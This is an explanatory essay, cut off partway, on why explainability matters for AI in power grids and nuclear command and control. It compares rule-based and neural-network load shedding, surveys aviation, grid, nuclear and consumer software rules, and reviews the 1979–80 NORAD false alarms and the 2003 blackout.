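# Why explainability matters for AI systems that control critical infrastructure and nuclear command

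## The systems, the software and what it means to explain a failure

Explainable AI is the field of research and engineering that tries to help people find out why an AI system produced a given output. It is needed because of how engineers build these systems. Programmers write ordinary software line by line, so someone can later trace an output back to the lines that produced it. To make a machine-learning model, engineers supply examples, and an automatic procedure adjusts the model's parameters, often millions or billions of numbers, until its outputs fit the examples. A person can read every parameter and still not learn why the model gave one output rather than another. A trained model is opaque if nobody can trace its outputs to reasons a person can check, even with full access to its parameters.

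Companies have put opaque models into phones and search engines without worrying much about whether their failures can be explained. Power-grid operators and nuclear forces are now adopting machine learning too, and a common argument holds that they should not accept the same opacity. An unexplained failure that wastes a minute of a phone user's time would, on this argument, destroy any justified trust in a system if it happened in software that runs a grid, an aircraft or a nuclear force. Judging the argument requires some knowledge of what these systems do, where they use machine learning today, and what an investigator loses when the software that failed is opaque.

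### How a grid stays in balance

A power grid stores almost no energy in its wires, so generators must always produce as much power as customers are using. The frequency of the alternating current shows how well the two match. In North America the target is 60 cycles a second, or 60 hertz (Hz). When a large plant fails, the remaining generators briefly cover the gap with energy from their own spinning mass. This slows them down, and the frequency falls across the whole interconnected region. Within seconds, speed governors at the other plants let in more steam or water. The control centre sends plants new output targets every few seconds to bring the frequency back to 60 Hz, and roughly every five minutes its software recalculates the cheapest mix of plants that can meet demand.

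If the frequency keeps falling, relays (devices that trip switches automatically) cut off blocks of customers to prevent a larger blackout. Engineers call this load shedding. Low frequency can damage steam turbines, so power plants disconnect from the grid to protect them, and each disconnection makes the shortage worse.

The people who oversee all this use an energy management system, the central software of a control room. It gathers measurements from substations every few seconds. Some are wrong and some are missing, so a program called a state estimator computes the voltages and power flows that best fit both the readings and the physics of the circuit. Another program uses that estimate to simulate the loss of each important line, transformer and generator in turn. Operators must run the grid so that it survives the loss of any one element, a rule called N-1. If losing line A would overload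 line B, the operators lower output at one plant and raise it at another in advance. The basic rule stops at one element partly because a system of 10,000 elements has 10,000 single losses to check, but almost 50 million pairs.

None of this software is simple. But its equations are in textbooks, and an engineer who doubts a result can recompute it.

### What nuclear command has to do

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) comprises the systems that warn of attack, support the leader's decision and carry orders to nuclear forces. Hays (2026), in *On the Precipice*, a study for the Federation of American Scientists, takes a list of five functions from the US government's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review:

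- detection, warning and attack characterisation, in which satellites and radars pick up a launch and crews judge what it is;
- adaptive nuclear planning, which fits prepared strike options to the crisis at hand;
- conferencing, which connects the president, who alone can order nuclear use, with commanders and advisers;
- receipt and execution of the president's orders;
- management and direction of the forces, including whatever survives a first strike.

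A missile launched from another continent may leave 15 to 30 minutes for the steps from warning to order, while one launched from a nearby submarine leaves only a few minutes.

The design has to meet two demands, which US planners call the always/never rule. Weapons must always work as the president orders (positive control), and nobody must ever be able to use them without the president's authorisation (negative control). Nuclear surety is the US programme of safety, security and control meant to meet both demands. Much of it consists of obstacles to using a weapon. Two people must act independently before a critical step can go ahead, and no single person holds all the information needed to complete it. Most of the weapons have electronic locks that stay shut until a crew enters an authenticated code. Hays points out that the designers wanted these locks to slow things down.

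Engineers who set load-shedding relays face the same two demands on a smaller scale. A relay must trip when the grid needs it to, which they call dependability, and must not trip otherwise, which they call security. Reducing one type of error tends to increase the other.

### Where machine learning works today

The oldest use of AI on grids is forecasting. Utilities began to predict demand with neural networks in the 1990s. PJM, which runs the bulk power system (the large generators and high-voltage lines, as distinct from local distribution) in all or part of 13 US states and Washington, DC, held a conference on AI in October 2026. In *First GridAdvance Summit Explores Applying AI to the RTO*, PJM's chief strategy officer, Khan (2026), said AI tools can improve the company's forecasts, assess the health of transformers, and help to train operators and plan outages, the periods when equipment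 is out of service for maintenance. The only tool he described as already in use is HyperQ, which PJM deployed with Google's Tapestry project. It reviews applications to connect new power plants and flags gaps in the developers' proof that they control the site. The US Energy Department is paying for tools more directly involved in running the grid, including real-time support for operators, as Larson (2026) reported in July in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*.

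Much of the documented use of AI around nuclear forces is for maintenance. BigDATAwire (2022) described models from the company Virtualitics for predicting repairs to US bombers and intercontinental missiles. According to Breaking Defense's *Air Force seeks AI tool to help manage Minuteman III ICBM sustainment* (2026), the Air Force asked industry in July 2026 for an AI agent (a system that carries out multi-step tasks by itself) to gather maintenance data and design drawings for its Minuteman III missiles from about 60 unconnected sources.

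Missile-warning systems use written rules to identify launches and pass the result to human operators for validation, according to Mishra and Reiner (2025) in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*. They add that security planners have historically preferred systems whose reasoning is transparent, predictable and verifiable. Newer software combines and filters sensor data. Pathfinder, a tool at the North American Aerospace Defense Command, merges feeds from more than 300 sensors into one picture. In 2024, Northrop Grumman was developing a machine-learning program for the US Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to weed out false missile tracks, according to Agahi (2026) in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*.

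Nobody has publicly reported a US grid operator or a nuclear command handing final control to an opaque model. The latest statements are consistent with this. Khan, speaking only for PJM, wrote on October 19, 2026, "We're not talking about autonomous operation of the grid." The Air Force mentioned no role for AI in launching or operating the Minuteman missiles. Hays found in January 2026 that the United States had made no explicit policy decision to put AI into the critical decision points of NC3. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, told the Senate in 2025 that a human would stay "in the loop" for every action critical to a decision on nuclear use. Congress has written a similar policy into law. *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, June 2026) describes AI in nuclear operations as "taking a back seat" to other uses at the Pentagon, with some work under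 way on NC3 cybersecurity.

The evidence for other countries is thinner. Just over half of the nine nuclear-armed states have said explicitly that they intend to keep human control over nuclear use, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2025). The institute's 2026 yearbook, as summarised by The News (2026), says AI in nuclear command is believed to be limited to support such as maintenance and monitoring. That caution is warranted, because SIPRI (2026) had to rely on technical, media and industry reports for its survey of China, India and the United States, where official policy is unclear.

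A focus on who has final control may also miss AI's influence on earlier steps. In the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, published on September 17, 2026, Isabelle Williams argued that AI is already entering intelligence analysis, cyber operations, targeting and decision support. A leader who relies on an AI-generated assessment, or has no time to do without one, keeps the authority to decide but perhaps little ability to judge independently. Williams also wrote that some assumptions behind earlier safety reviews may no longer hold: that systems behave largely as designed, that human judgement stays central, and that engineers can adequately test what they install. Hays rates predictive maintenance as low risk and automated sorting of information for commanders as medium risk. His highest category covers threat assessments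 and launch-on-warning decisions that rely on opaque or unverified models.

### One wrong blackout, investigated twice

To see what opacity changes, suppose two utilities protect their grids against falling frequency. The first utility gives each relay a written rule to cut off a particular block of customers if the frequency stays below 59.3 Hz for a tenth of a second. The second uses a neural network that takes in 400 measurements from across its territory (frequencies, voltages, line flows, switch positions) and outputs how much load to cut and where. Its engineers trained it on simulated emergencies, and in tests it saved the grid as often as the rule did while cutting off fewer people. One afternoon, each system wrongly blacks out 20,000 homes while the wider grid is running normally at 60 Hz.

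At the first utility, the investigator opens the relay's recording and finds that the frequency was below 59.3 Hz for 0.12 seconds, so the relay followed its rule. She still has to explain why the reading was low when every other substation had 60 Hz. She learns from the log of switch operations that a lightning strike had briefly disconnected the line that feeds the substation. Large motors at a nearby factory kept spinning, and as they slowed they briefly acted as generators, producing the falling frequency that the relay measured. The line came back a second later, but the homes stayed dark because the relay had already cut them off.

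She plays the recorded waveform into an identical relay on a test bench, and the relay trips. She adds a setting that blocks it from tripping while the voltage is abnormally low, then plays the waveform again. This time it does not trip. When she plays a recording of a real shortage of generation, it trips as it should. She then looks up every other relay near large motors that lacks the new setting. She has found the root cause, the factor whose removal would have prevented the failure, and identified other relays that could fail the same way.

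The investigator at the second utility starts with records that are at least as good. He has all 400 inputs and every parameter, and when he runs the network on those inputs again, he gets the same wrong output. If a sensor was faulty, he can correct its reading and see whether the output changes. If the sensors were sound, he can vary the inputs one at a time. He finds that a slightly higher voltage at one substation, a lower flow on a line 100 kilometres away, or a different position for one switch would each have prevented the blackout. Each of these looks like a root cause, but he still doesn't know in which other states of the grid the network would make the same mistake. He can't try every combination, because 400 inputs form 79,800 pairs and more than 10 million triples, and he would also have to choose how far to move each value.

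He can use a separate program to rank the inputs by their influence on the output, but he must then ask whether the ranking is accurate. He can also add the data from that afternoon to the training set and retrain the network, which will then probably handle that afternoon correctly. But retraining changes parameters throughout the network, which also changes its outputs in situations unrelated to the incident, so he has to repeat all the tests. After all this, he still cannot write the list that his counterpart wrote.

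The second utility may still have the better grid if its network blacks out fewer people over ten years. Investigations of conventional equipment sometimes fail too, because a recorder was broken or the evidence burned. The second utility could also add a simple check that blocks all load shedding while the frequency is above 59.5 Hz, which would have prevented this incident without any explanation. But it doesn't know whether the incident was a freak event or one of a thousand grid states that would cause the same result.

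### Explanation, verification and trust

The two investigations illustrate the main terms. An explanation is an account of why a system produced a given output, good enough to predict when it would do so again. The account of the factory motors meets that standard. Interpretability is the degree to which people can understand how a model works inside, and also the name of the research that tries to increase it. A post-hoc explanation, such as the ranking of inputs, comes from a separate method after an opaque model has given its output. However plausible it sounds, it is faithful only if it reports what actually determined that output. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) likewise distinguishes narratives that rationalise an outcome from explanations that somebody can test. It treats auditability, the ability to reconstruct what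 happened and who was responsible, as a separate property. For example, the second utility could have perfect logs of its network and still be unable to explain the network's output.

Verification means checking a system against a specification, an exact statement of what it must and must not do. Testing is one way to check. The strictest way is formal verification, which proves mathematically that the system meets a stated property for every input in a defined range. Verification and explanation are each possible without the other. An engineer might prove that the network never sheds load above 59.5 Hz without learning why it sheds load at all. Likewise, the factory-motor explanation does not prove that the relay has no other faults.

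Trust is people's willingness to rely on a system, and a system is trustworthy if it deserves that trust. People can trust a bad system or distrust a good one, so trust is justified only when it rests on evidence of trustworthiness. Al-Refai and colleagues tie trustworthiness to resilience. In their view, a system deserves trust to the extent that it can foresee trouble, keep working through it, and recover and adjust afterwards, while staying within acceptable limits. They list interpretability as one of five dimensions, alongside safety, robustness, accountability and security. Much of the dispute is about whether strength in the other four can make up for weak interpretability.

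### Three claims in one

The statement that critical systems need explainable AI combines three claims about different people, and evidence for one may not support the others.

One version of the argument for explainability is that engineers need explanations to repair systems. The load-shedding case partly supports this. The second utility can change its network and restrict what it can do, but it cannot show that it has removed the fault. How much that matters depends on how well testing or proof can substitute for an explanation.

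Another version of the argument is that operators need explanations in order to intervene. Hays writes that commanders and civilian leaders must understand why an AI system gives a particular assessment. The worry is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. But an explanation helps only if the operator has time to read it. An operator weighing next week's outage plan has hours, but no one can read an explanation in the tenth of a second before a relay trips. Missile warning allows minutes, which must be shared among everyone who has to judge the data.

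Finally, the public is said to need explanations in order to trust these systems. Few of the people in those 20,000 homes would read a relay recording, and fewer could understand one. If an explanation affects their trust, it probably does so indirectly, by leading them to believe that someone competent and independent has understood what went wrong. This is a claim about psychology and institutions, so an explanation could increase public trust in a system that engineers have no good reason to rely on, or fail to increase it in a system that they have good reason to rely on.

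## What the rules demand of aircraft, grid, nuclear weapon and consumer software

If the public trusts a grid or an airliner because someone competent has checked it, it matters what that person has to check. Aviation authorities expect a reason for every line of code. Grid regulators hardly look at code, and a phone maker can sell software that nobody outside the company has read. The table compares the four fields, mostly under US rules.

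| | Aircraft | Power grid | Nuclear weapons | Consumer devices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tolerated failure rate | One per billion flight hours for each type of catastrophic failure | No figure for software; the grid must survive the loss of any one element | Accidental detonation: one in a billion per weapon lifetime, one in a million per accident | None |
| Required evidence | Requirements traced to code and tests | Studies, maintenance records, staff training | Traced requirements, readable source code, tests, a search for sabotage | Usually none in advance |
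| Who checks it | Aviation authority or its delegates | Auditors, who check the utility rather than its software | A separate verification team and a military safety office | The maker; a court if someone sues |
| Duty to investigate | Governments must investigate accidents | Owners must look for the cause when a relay misoperates | The military must review its practices after theft, sabotage and similar acts; separate rules cover accidents | None for ordinary faults; EU makers must investigate safety complaints |
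| What happens after a failure | Compulsory repairs, sometimes grounding | A correction plan that also considers other sites; possible fines | The software returns to a safe state; changed software needs new checks | An update, a recall or damages |

### Aircraft

Regulators call a failure catastrophic if it would kill many people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. An airliner's manufacturer must show that each such failure would occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours, and that no single fault could cause it. A billion hours is more than 100,000 years, so engineers can't confirm the rate by flying and calculate it from the failure rates of parts. This works for parts that wear out, such as pumps. Software instead makes the same mistake whenever the same conditions return, and engineers have no agreed way to calculate how often it will do so.

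DO-178C, the standard that aviation authorities accept for airborne software, sets objectives for the development process but contains no failure rate. RTCA, a US standards body, published it in 2011. The number of objectives depends on how much harm a fault could do. Software whose failure could be catastrophic (Level A) must meet 71, and software whose failure would be minor (Level D) must meet 26. For 30 of the Level A objectives, someone other than the person who did the work must check it.

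Most of the objectives depend on tracing requirements to code and tests. Suppose an airliner needs a warning if it comes in to land with its wheels up. Developers write a precise requirement that the alarm must sound if the altitude is below 800 feet, the flaps are in the landing position and the wheels are not locked down. They write code for it and record the link. Another engineer derives tests from the requirement, not from the code. At Level A, the tests must show that each condition can change the result by itself, which takes four tests here. In one, all three conditions hold and the alarm sounds. In each of the other three, a different condition fails and the alarm stays silent.

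The links must also work backwards. If the tests don't run a line of code, someone has to find out why it is there. A test or a requirement may be missing, or the line may have no purpose and have to be removed. When developers add a requirement that doesn't come from a higher one, they must give their reason and tell the safety engineers. An investigator can then use the file to trace a wrong output to the code that produced it, the requirement behind that code and the test that should have caught the fault.

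Investigators use such files. An international convention requires the country where an airliner crashes to investigate, in order to prevent another crash rather than to assign blame. If other aircraft may share the fault that caused the crash, the aviation authority can issue an airworthiness directive, which makes the repair compulsory for every aircraft of that type.

### Power grids

No regulator sets a failure rate for grid software. Planners in much of North America aim for enough generating capacity that supply falls short on no more than one day in ten years, but that target doesn't cover software. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the mandatory reliability standards, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission approves them and can fine violators more than $1 million a day. Auditors check whether a utility has done its studies, maintained its relays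 and trained its staff. NERC requires certification for control-room operators but not for the software they use.

NERC's standard PRC-004, which covers relays that trip when they shouldn't or don't trip when they should, comes closest to the problem of the two wrong blackouts. Once a relay has operated, its owner has 120 days to decide whether it did so wrongly. If it did, the owner must keep looking for the cause, taking at least one investigative step every two quarters. Within 60 days of finding the cause, the owner must normally draw up a plan to correct it and consider whether the plan should also apply to relays elsewhere. In the blackout example, only the first investigator could list those other relays at risk.

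The second utility might still comply, because PRC-004 also lets an owner close the investigation by declaring that it found no cause. (The standard covers relays that trip parts of the bulk power system, so it would probably not apply to a relay that cuts off only local customers.) Misoperations are also common, making up roughly 5 to 8 percent of protection-system operations in recent years by NERC's count. Utilities can tolerate this because other relays provide backup and most misoperations black out few people or none.

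In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, its Australian counterpart and agencies from five other countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means the computers that control physical equipment. The agencies advise owners to test AI before connecting it, keep people responsible for decisions, and have a way to run the plant without AI. They list poor explainability as a risk because it makes errors harder to diagnose, and they advise against letting large language models make safety decisions. Utilities are not required to follow this guidance.

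### Nuclear weapons

US nuclear weapons have numerical limits as strict as those for aircraft. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety*, a handbook chapter, gives three of them:

- In normal conditions, before a weapon receives its enabling and arming signals, the chance of a premature nuclear detonation must not exceed one in a billion over the weapon's lifetime.
- In an accident such as a crash or a fire, before the weapon receives its enabling signals, the chance must not exceed one in a million.
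- If the conventional explosive goes off at a single point, the chance of a nuclear yield above the equivalent of four pounds of TNT must not exceed one in a million.

Designers rely mainly on passive hardware to meet these limits. A barrier keeps stray electricity away from the parts that set off the weapon. Electricity can cross the barrier only through switches called stronglinks. Each stronglink lets it through only after receiving one complex pattern of long and short pulses, and locks if it receives any other. A person must enter one of the patterns, because the weapon may not store it. Another usually comes from a sensor that recognises the expected flight path. The weapon also cannot detonate without parts called weaklinks, which fail at fairly low levels of heat or shock, so a fire should disable the weapon before destroying the barrier. Engineers can explain each of these safeguards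 in a sentence or two, and outsiders can judge whether the explanation makes sense.

The limits cover accidents to the weapon, but not mistakes by the people or systems that order its use. If a president ordered a strike because of a false warning, the weapons could detonate without exceeding any of the three limits.

Instruction 3150.02, the Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon Systems Surety Program* (2024), sets policy for the whole programme. It contains no numerical limits and doesn't mention AI. Its four standards are to prevent a nuclear yield in an accident, deliberate use without authority, inadvertent arming or launch, and unauthorised access or actions "by physical or digital means". The last replaced a vaguer standard about adequate security. In its announcement, *DOD Reissues Nuclear Weapons Systems Surety Program Standards*, the department presented the new version as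 a way to bring cybersecurity into surety. The glossary defines "prevent" as minimising the possibility of an event, without absolute assurance, which is weaker than the "never" of the always/never rule.

The instruction also requires a review of practices after a nuclear weapon incident, but it defines an incident as an intentional act, such as theft or sabotage. An unintentional software fault therefore wouldn't require that review. The Air Force has separate procedures for accidents and for lesser safety deficiencies, and units report the deficiencies under the code name Dull Sword.

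The Department of the Air Force's manual *Safety Design Criteria for Nuclear Weapon Systems Software* (2020, amended 2022) covers software in much more detail. As in aviation, developers must trace each safety requirement through the design and the code to the tests. The software may not modify its own instructions or contain unused code. It may send the final, irreversible signal to launch or release a weapon only after two distinct human actions, and a single action must be enough to cancel.

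The people who check the most sensitive software must belong to a different company or government organisation from the people who wrote it. The developer may not hire a former checker to work on the same software for three years, or for one release cycle if that is longer. The checkers devise their own tests, look for deliberate sabotage as well as mistakes, and keep their methods from the developer. At the end they compile the source code themselves and compare the result, bit by bit, with what the developer delivered.

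A neural network with frozen parameters could easily pass some of these rules, because it does not modify itself and the short program that runs it has no unused lines. It would have trouble with the manual's statement that source code, even if a tool generated it, should be "intelligible and easily audited" by the checkers. The parameters would be hard to exempt, because the manual's definition of software includes parameters and data files that affect what the weapon system does. Still, the statement is not an absolute ban. It uses "should" where the binding requirements use "shall", and a programme office can apply for a deviation from any requirement it cannot meet.

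The manual covers software that handles data used to target, arm, launch, release or monitor a weapon, or to make one safe. It exempts software that plans aircraft missions, on the grounds that the operator expresses human intent by entering the target data into the weapon system. Software that only warns of an attack or analyses intelligence also seems to fall outside the manual's scope, although classified rules may cover it. So the clearest public requirement for readable code applies to software close to the weapon, while AI is entering the analysis on which a leader would rely.

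According to the Nautilus Institute's *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01*, US Strategic Command measures NC3 reliability as the probability that crews will receive a valid order and do everything necessary to carry it out, and requires tests of the whole path from message to weapon release. This is evidence for the "always" half of the rule, but it doesn't show whether the assessment behind the order was right.

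The Air Force is revising its manual. According to Segura's *DAF Weapons Safety Division rewrites nuclear safety design criteria*, the Air Force brought together more than 80 specialists in 2025 for a three-day rewrite, partly to keep up with emerging technology, and expected to publish the result that year. No new edition appears to be public yet, so it isn't clear whether the sentence about intelligible code will remain.

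### Consumer devices

Apple's licence for the iPhone's operating system is fairly typical of consumer software. Apple supplies the software "as is", without a warranty, and limits its liability to $250 except where the law requires more. Apple also states in the licence that the software is unsuitable for running nuclear facilities, air traffic control or weapons systems. If an app crashes, nobody has a duty to find out why, though the maker may collect crash reports and fix the fault.

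A new EU product liability directive treats software, including AI, as a product. It applies to products that go on sale after December 9, 2026. If a defect causes death, injury, damage to private property or the loss of private data, the maker must pay compensation even if it was not careless, and it cannot use a licence to avoid liability. Users cannot claim compensation under the directive for a fault that only wastes their time.

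The directive eases the burden of proof when a product is opaque. Claimants normally have to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm. If technical complexity makes either excessively difficult to prove, they need only show that it is likely, and the court must then presume it unless the maker proves otherwise. The preamble gives AI as an example and adds that claimants needn't explain the system's characteristics. A company that can't explain its model may therefore lose in court, but the directive doesn't forbid it to keep selling the model. Relying on compensation instead of explanation is sensible for a phone, and perhaps for a blackout that spoils some frozen food, but it can't work for a mistaken nuclear launch.

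### Why a trained network breaks the trace

Suppose a neural network finds the runway in pictures from a camera on an aircraft's nose. It is easy to write the top-level requirement that the network must locate the runway from three kilometres away in daylight. Under DO-178C, developers would then have to break this down into requirements so detailed that a programmer could write code from them. Nobody knows how to do that, because a runway can be wet, snow-covered, half in shadow or next to a similar-looking road. Engineers use machine learning for this task because they can't write down what distinguishes a runway in every picture.

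The program that runs a network for finding runways in pictures can be traced, and it consists mostly of multiplications and additions. Processing one picture usually executes every line and takes every branch. The coverage tests that would expose an unexplained line in ordinary software are therefore complete after a picture or two, but they reveal almost nothing about when the network finds runways.

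What the network does depends on its parameters. DO-178C covers data that control a program, such as a table of engine limits, and developers must show that the values are correct. But no requirement specifies what value an individual network parameter should have. Each parameter affects the output for many pictures, and each output depends on many parameters, so an engineer can't link any one parameter to "daylight" or "three kilometres". For the same reason, nobody can trace the parameters back to requirements to find any that serve none. If a network had learned to look for the car park beside the runway, a reviewer would find no line of code that showed it.

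In effect, the training pictures have replaced the detailed requirements. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has built its proposed substitute, learning assurance, on this idea. It asks developers to do roughly the following:

1. Define the conditions in which the network will work, such as distances, angles, light and weather.
2. Derive requirements for the data from those conditions, then show that the pictures are accurate, correctly labelled and representative of the whole range.
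3. Keep the pictures for the final test apart from those used in training.
4. Record and justify the choice of network and training method.
5. Measure how well the trained network does on the unseen pictures, and how much its output changes when the input changes slightly.
6. Turn the network into aircraft software under the usual rules, and check that it still behaves as it did after training.

An independent reviewer then checks the data and the training. The chain now runs from requirement to operating conditions, then to data, and finally to measured performance. Following it would reveal that a developer had no pictures of wet runways. However, it ends in a statistic about the network's behaviour, whereas the old chain ended in a reason for each part of the code.

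EASA asks separately for explainability, both for the people who use the system in flight and for the engineers and investigators who study it on the ground. It accepts that developers may be unable to open the "black box" far enough, and says they should then reduce the remaining risk by other means, such as monitoring the network in operation.

Little of this is binding. EASA published the second issue of its guidance in March 2024 and opened its first formal proposal on trustworthy AI for consultation in November 2025, with comments due in February 2026. The engineering society SAE International and EUROCAE, a European standards body for aviation electronics, are jointly writing an industry standard for machine learning, known as ARP6983 and ED-324. It was still a draft at the end of 2025, and its first version covers networks that developers train in advance and then freeze. Neither effort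 yet appears to give manufacturers an established way to get approval for a network whose failure could be catastrophic.

### Rules about explanation itself

The EU's AI Act is the most detailed law on AI in infrastructure. It classes AI systems as high-risk if they serve as safety components in running critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) describes safety components as those whose failure may endanger health, safety or property and seriously disrupt the service. An AI system that sheds load to protect the grid would probably qualify, while one that forecasts demand might not.

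Providers of high-risk systems must document them, make them robust, monitor them after sale and report serious incidents. Sharma and Pursiainen point out that the Act doesn't prohibit fully automated operation. It does require that competent people be able to oversee the system and, where relevant, that the system have built-in limits it cannot override.

The Act demands less explanation than its reputation suggests. A high-risk system must be transparent enough for its users to interpret the output and use it appropriately, and the people who oversee it must know about automation bias. A utility could perhaps meet this with good documentation, a confidence score and a list of known weaknesses, none of which would reveal why the network blacked out 20,000 homes. The Act does give people a right to an explanation of some decisions that high-risk systems help to make about them, such as a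 bank's refusal of a loan based on an AI credit score. But it expressly exempts critical infrastructure, so the households that lost power couldn't use this right to demand an explanation.

An outside body also does not have to approve the system first, because providers of AI for infrastructure may assess their own systems. The rules are stricter after a failure. A provider must report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days of learning of it, and must investigate. Until it has informed the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could hinder a later search for the cause, so the second utility could not retrain its network that evening and discard the old version without telling them first.

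These duties were to apply from August 2, 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July, postponed them for infrastructure to December 2, 2027. The Act doesn't cover purely military systems.

Governments have made promises about human control of nuclear command but almost none about explanation. Section 1638 of the US defence authorisation act for 2025 is a statement of policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards. According to the text Hays quotes, these safeguards include validating messages from command authorities and requiring "positive human actions" to carry out a president's decision. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, but they did not say how either country could check the other's compliance. An opaque warning model would satisfy both texts as long as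 a person gave the order.

Later measures have not closed this gap. In December 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted a non-binding resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command, over the opposition of the United States and Russia. On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum to help national security agencies adopt AI faster. The memorandum revokes some of Biden's restrictions and makes the military chain of command, rather than external regulators, accountable for the use of AI, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*. It can't repeal section 1638, because Congress enacted that section into law.

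Congress has been moving the other way, at least on weapons in general. In June 2026, Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill to keep humans in authority over lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, 2026). The committee also approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026). Committee approval does not make these measures law, and Kelly's provision, too, is about who holds authority.

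The clearest demands for explanation come from outside government. In his study for the Federation of American Scientists, Hays calls for explainability and independent audits of AI in NC3. He defines explainability as transparent logic and steps that people can easily follow, and admits that this gets harder as AI becomes more capable. The audits would include attacks by friendly testers, stress tests and continuous verification. He considers systems without transparency or outside scrutiny an unacceptable risk in nuclear operations, and names commercial secrecy and excessive compartmentalisation as obstacles.

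A requirement for audits would leave room for neural networks, because auditors can attack and stress-test an opaque model, but a requirement for transparent logic in Hays's sense would exclude most of them. The stricter requirement would mainly extend to warning and decision support what the Air Force already expects of the code in its weapons.

The Federation of American Scientists' memo *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* proposes that the Pentagon and the nuclear weapons agency write a common method for assessing AI, with tests on realistic military data and with operators who are tired, distracted or under pressure. It treats opacity chiefly as a security problem, since tampering with a large model may go unnoticed. It adds that keeping a human in the loop doesn't deal with AI's other risks.

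### Do the rules require understanding?

Critics of the case for explainability can reasonably reply that most of these rules require evidence about a process, such as plans, reviews, links and test records. A manufacturer could meet all 71 objectives of DO-178C with software that does the wrong thing, because the standard requires code to be checked against requirements that may themselves be wrong. PRC-004 lets a utility stop looking for a cause without finding one. Critics can then ask why regulators should insist on understanding neural networks if they have never insisted on understanding before.

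This is correct about the wording of DO-178C, but it overlooks what the process forces people to do. To write a requirement for a piece of code, someone has to decide what the code is for, and a reviewer who must account for an unused line has to work out what it does. People come to understand the parts by doing this work, so the standard did not need to require that understanding explicitly. The Air Force does require it explicitly. Its manual allows checkers to use documents and models, but not as the sole basis of their judgement, and they must evaluate the source code. PRC-004 requires a utility to try to find a cause, though it allows for the possibility that the utility won't find one.

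With machine learning, understanding is no longer a by-product of thorough records. A developer can fully document the data, training and tests for a network that no one understands, and a regulator who checks only that the records are thorough will have no grounds to refuse it. EASA therefore had to list explainability as a separate objective.

The critics also have a precedent. ACAS X, a newer system for preventing mid-air collisions, tells pilots to climb or descend using a table of millions of numbers. A computer calculated the numbers by searching for the advice that best balanced the risk of collision against needless alarms. No one can give a separate reason for each entry, yet the US aviation authority accepted the system after extensive simulation.

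But the engineers specified what the computer should optimise, and the main table depends on only a few quantities, such as the difference in altitude, the two aircraft's climb rates and the time until they meet. The engineers can plot the advice across the whole range of these quantities, look for odd regions and ask why they are there. A network that reads a camera image has perhaps a million inputs, which is too many to plot this way.

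## Eight failures and what finding the cause did for trust

Regulators order investigations because they expect that finding the cause of a failure will prevent repeats and reassure the public. Eight failures between 1979 and 2025 allow a rough check on both expectations. The account below describes what failed in each case, how long it took to find the cause, what engineers could then do, and what happened to use, regulation or confidence.

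The findings come at two levels. A component-level explanation identifies the part that failed, such as a chip, a battery or a line of code. A system-level explanation covers why no safeguard caught the fault and why people acted on it or missed it.

### NORAD's false alarms, 1979 and 1980

On November 9, 1979, US command posts saw what looked like a mass Soviet missile attack. The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) had been running test data on its live computers, and some of the data reached the real warning displays. NORAD launched ten fighters, and the president's flying command post took off without him, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). Warning displays falsely showed missiles again on June 3, 1980, and bomber crews started their engines. According to Hart and Goldwater's *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning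 System* (1980), a faulty chip caused the second alert. NORAD constantly sent messages to the other command posts to check the lines. These messages had the format of a real warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go, and the chip changed some of the zeros to twos.

NORAD found the faulty equipment within days by running the system in the same configuration until the error recurred. When it did, on June 6, the bomber crews started their engines a second time. Yet engineers could not make the suspected chip fail again in tests. Investigators learned less about the 1979 alarm. After four months of work, Hartinger (1980), NORAD's commander, reported that nobody could replicate the exact failure and that the cause might be human error, computer error or both.

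Engineers could still block the routes through which such errors had spread. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, lists a $16 million test centre separate from the live computers, line checks that no longer resemble warnings, and a display that lets NORAD see what it is sending out.

Defense Secretary Harold Brown told President Carter in the memorandum *False Missile Alert* (Department of Defense, 1980) that the 1980 failures "weaken further my confidence in the computer system". He wanted the repairs made with minimal publicity. Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev had already complained about the 1979 alarm. The warning system stayed in service, and GAO told Congress in 1985 that false events were still occurring.

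### The alarm software in the 2003 blackout

At 2:14 p.m. on August 14, 2003, the alarm program in the control room of FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, stopped working and gave no sign that it had. Over the next hour and a half, three high-voltage lines sagged into trees and disconnected. The operators were relying on alarms and did not realise how weak their grid had become. Soon after 4 p.m., a cascade of disconnections blacked out about 50 million people in the United States and Canada.

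A joint US-Canadian task force published the sequence of events in three months and its final report in April 2004. General Electric, which had supplied the software, needed weeks to find the fault in millions of lines of code. Two processes could write to the same data at once if their timing coincided within milliseconds. This corrupted the data and sent the alarm program into an endless loop. General Electric said the product had run for more than three million hours at utilities without anyone seeing this happen.

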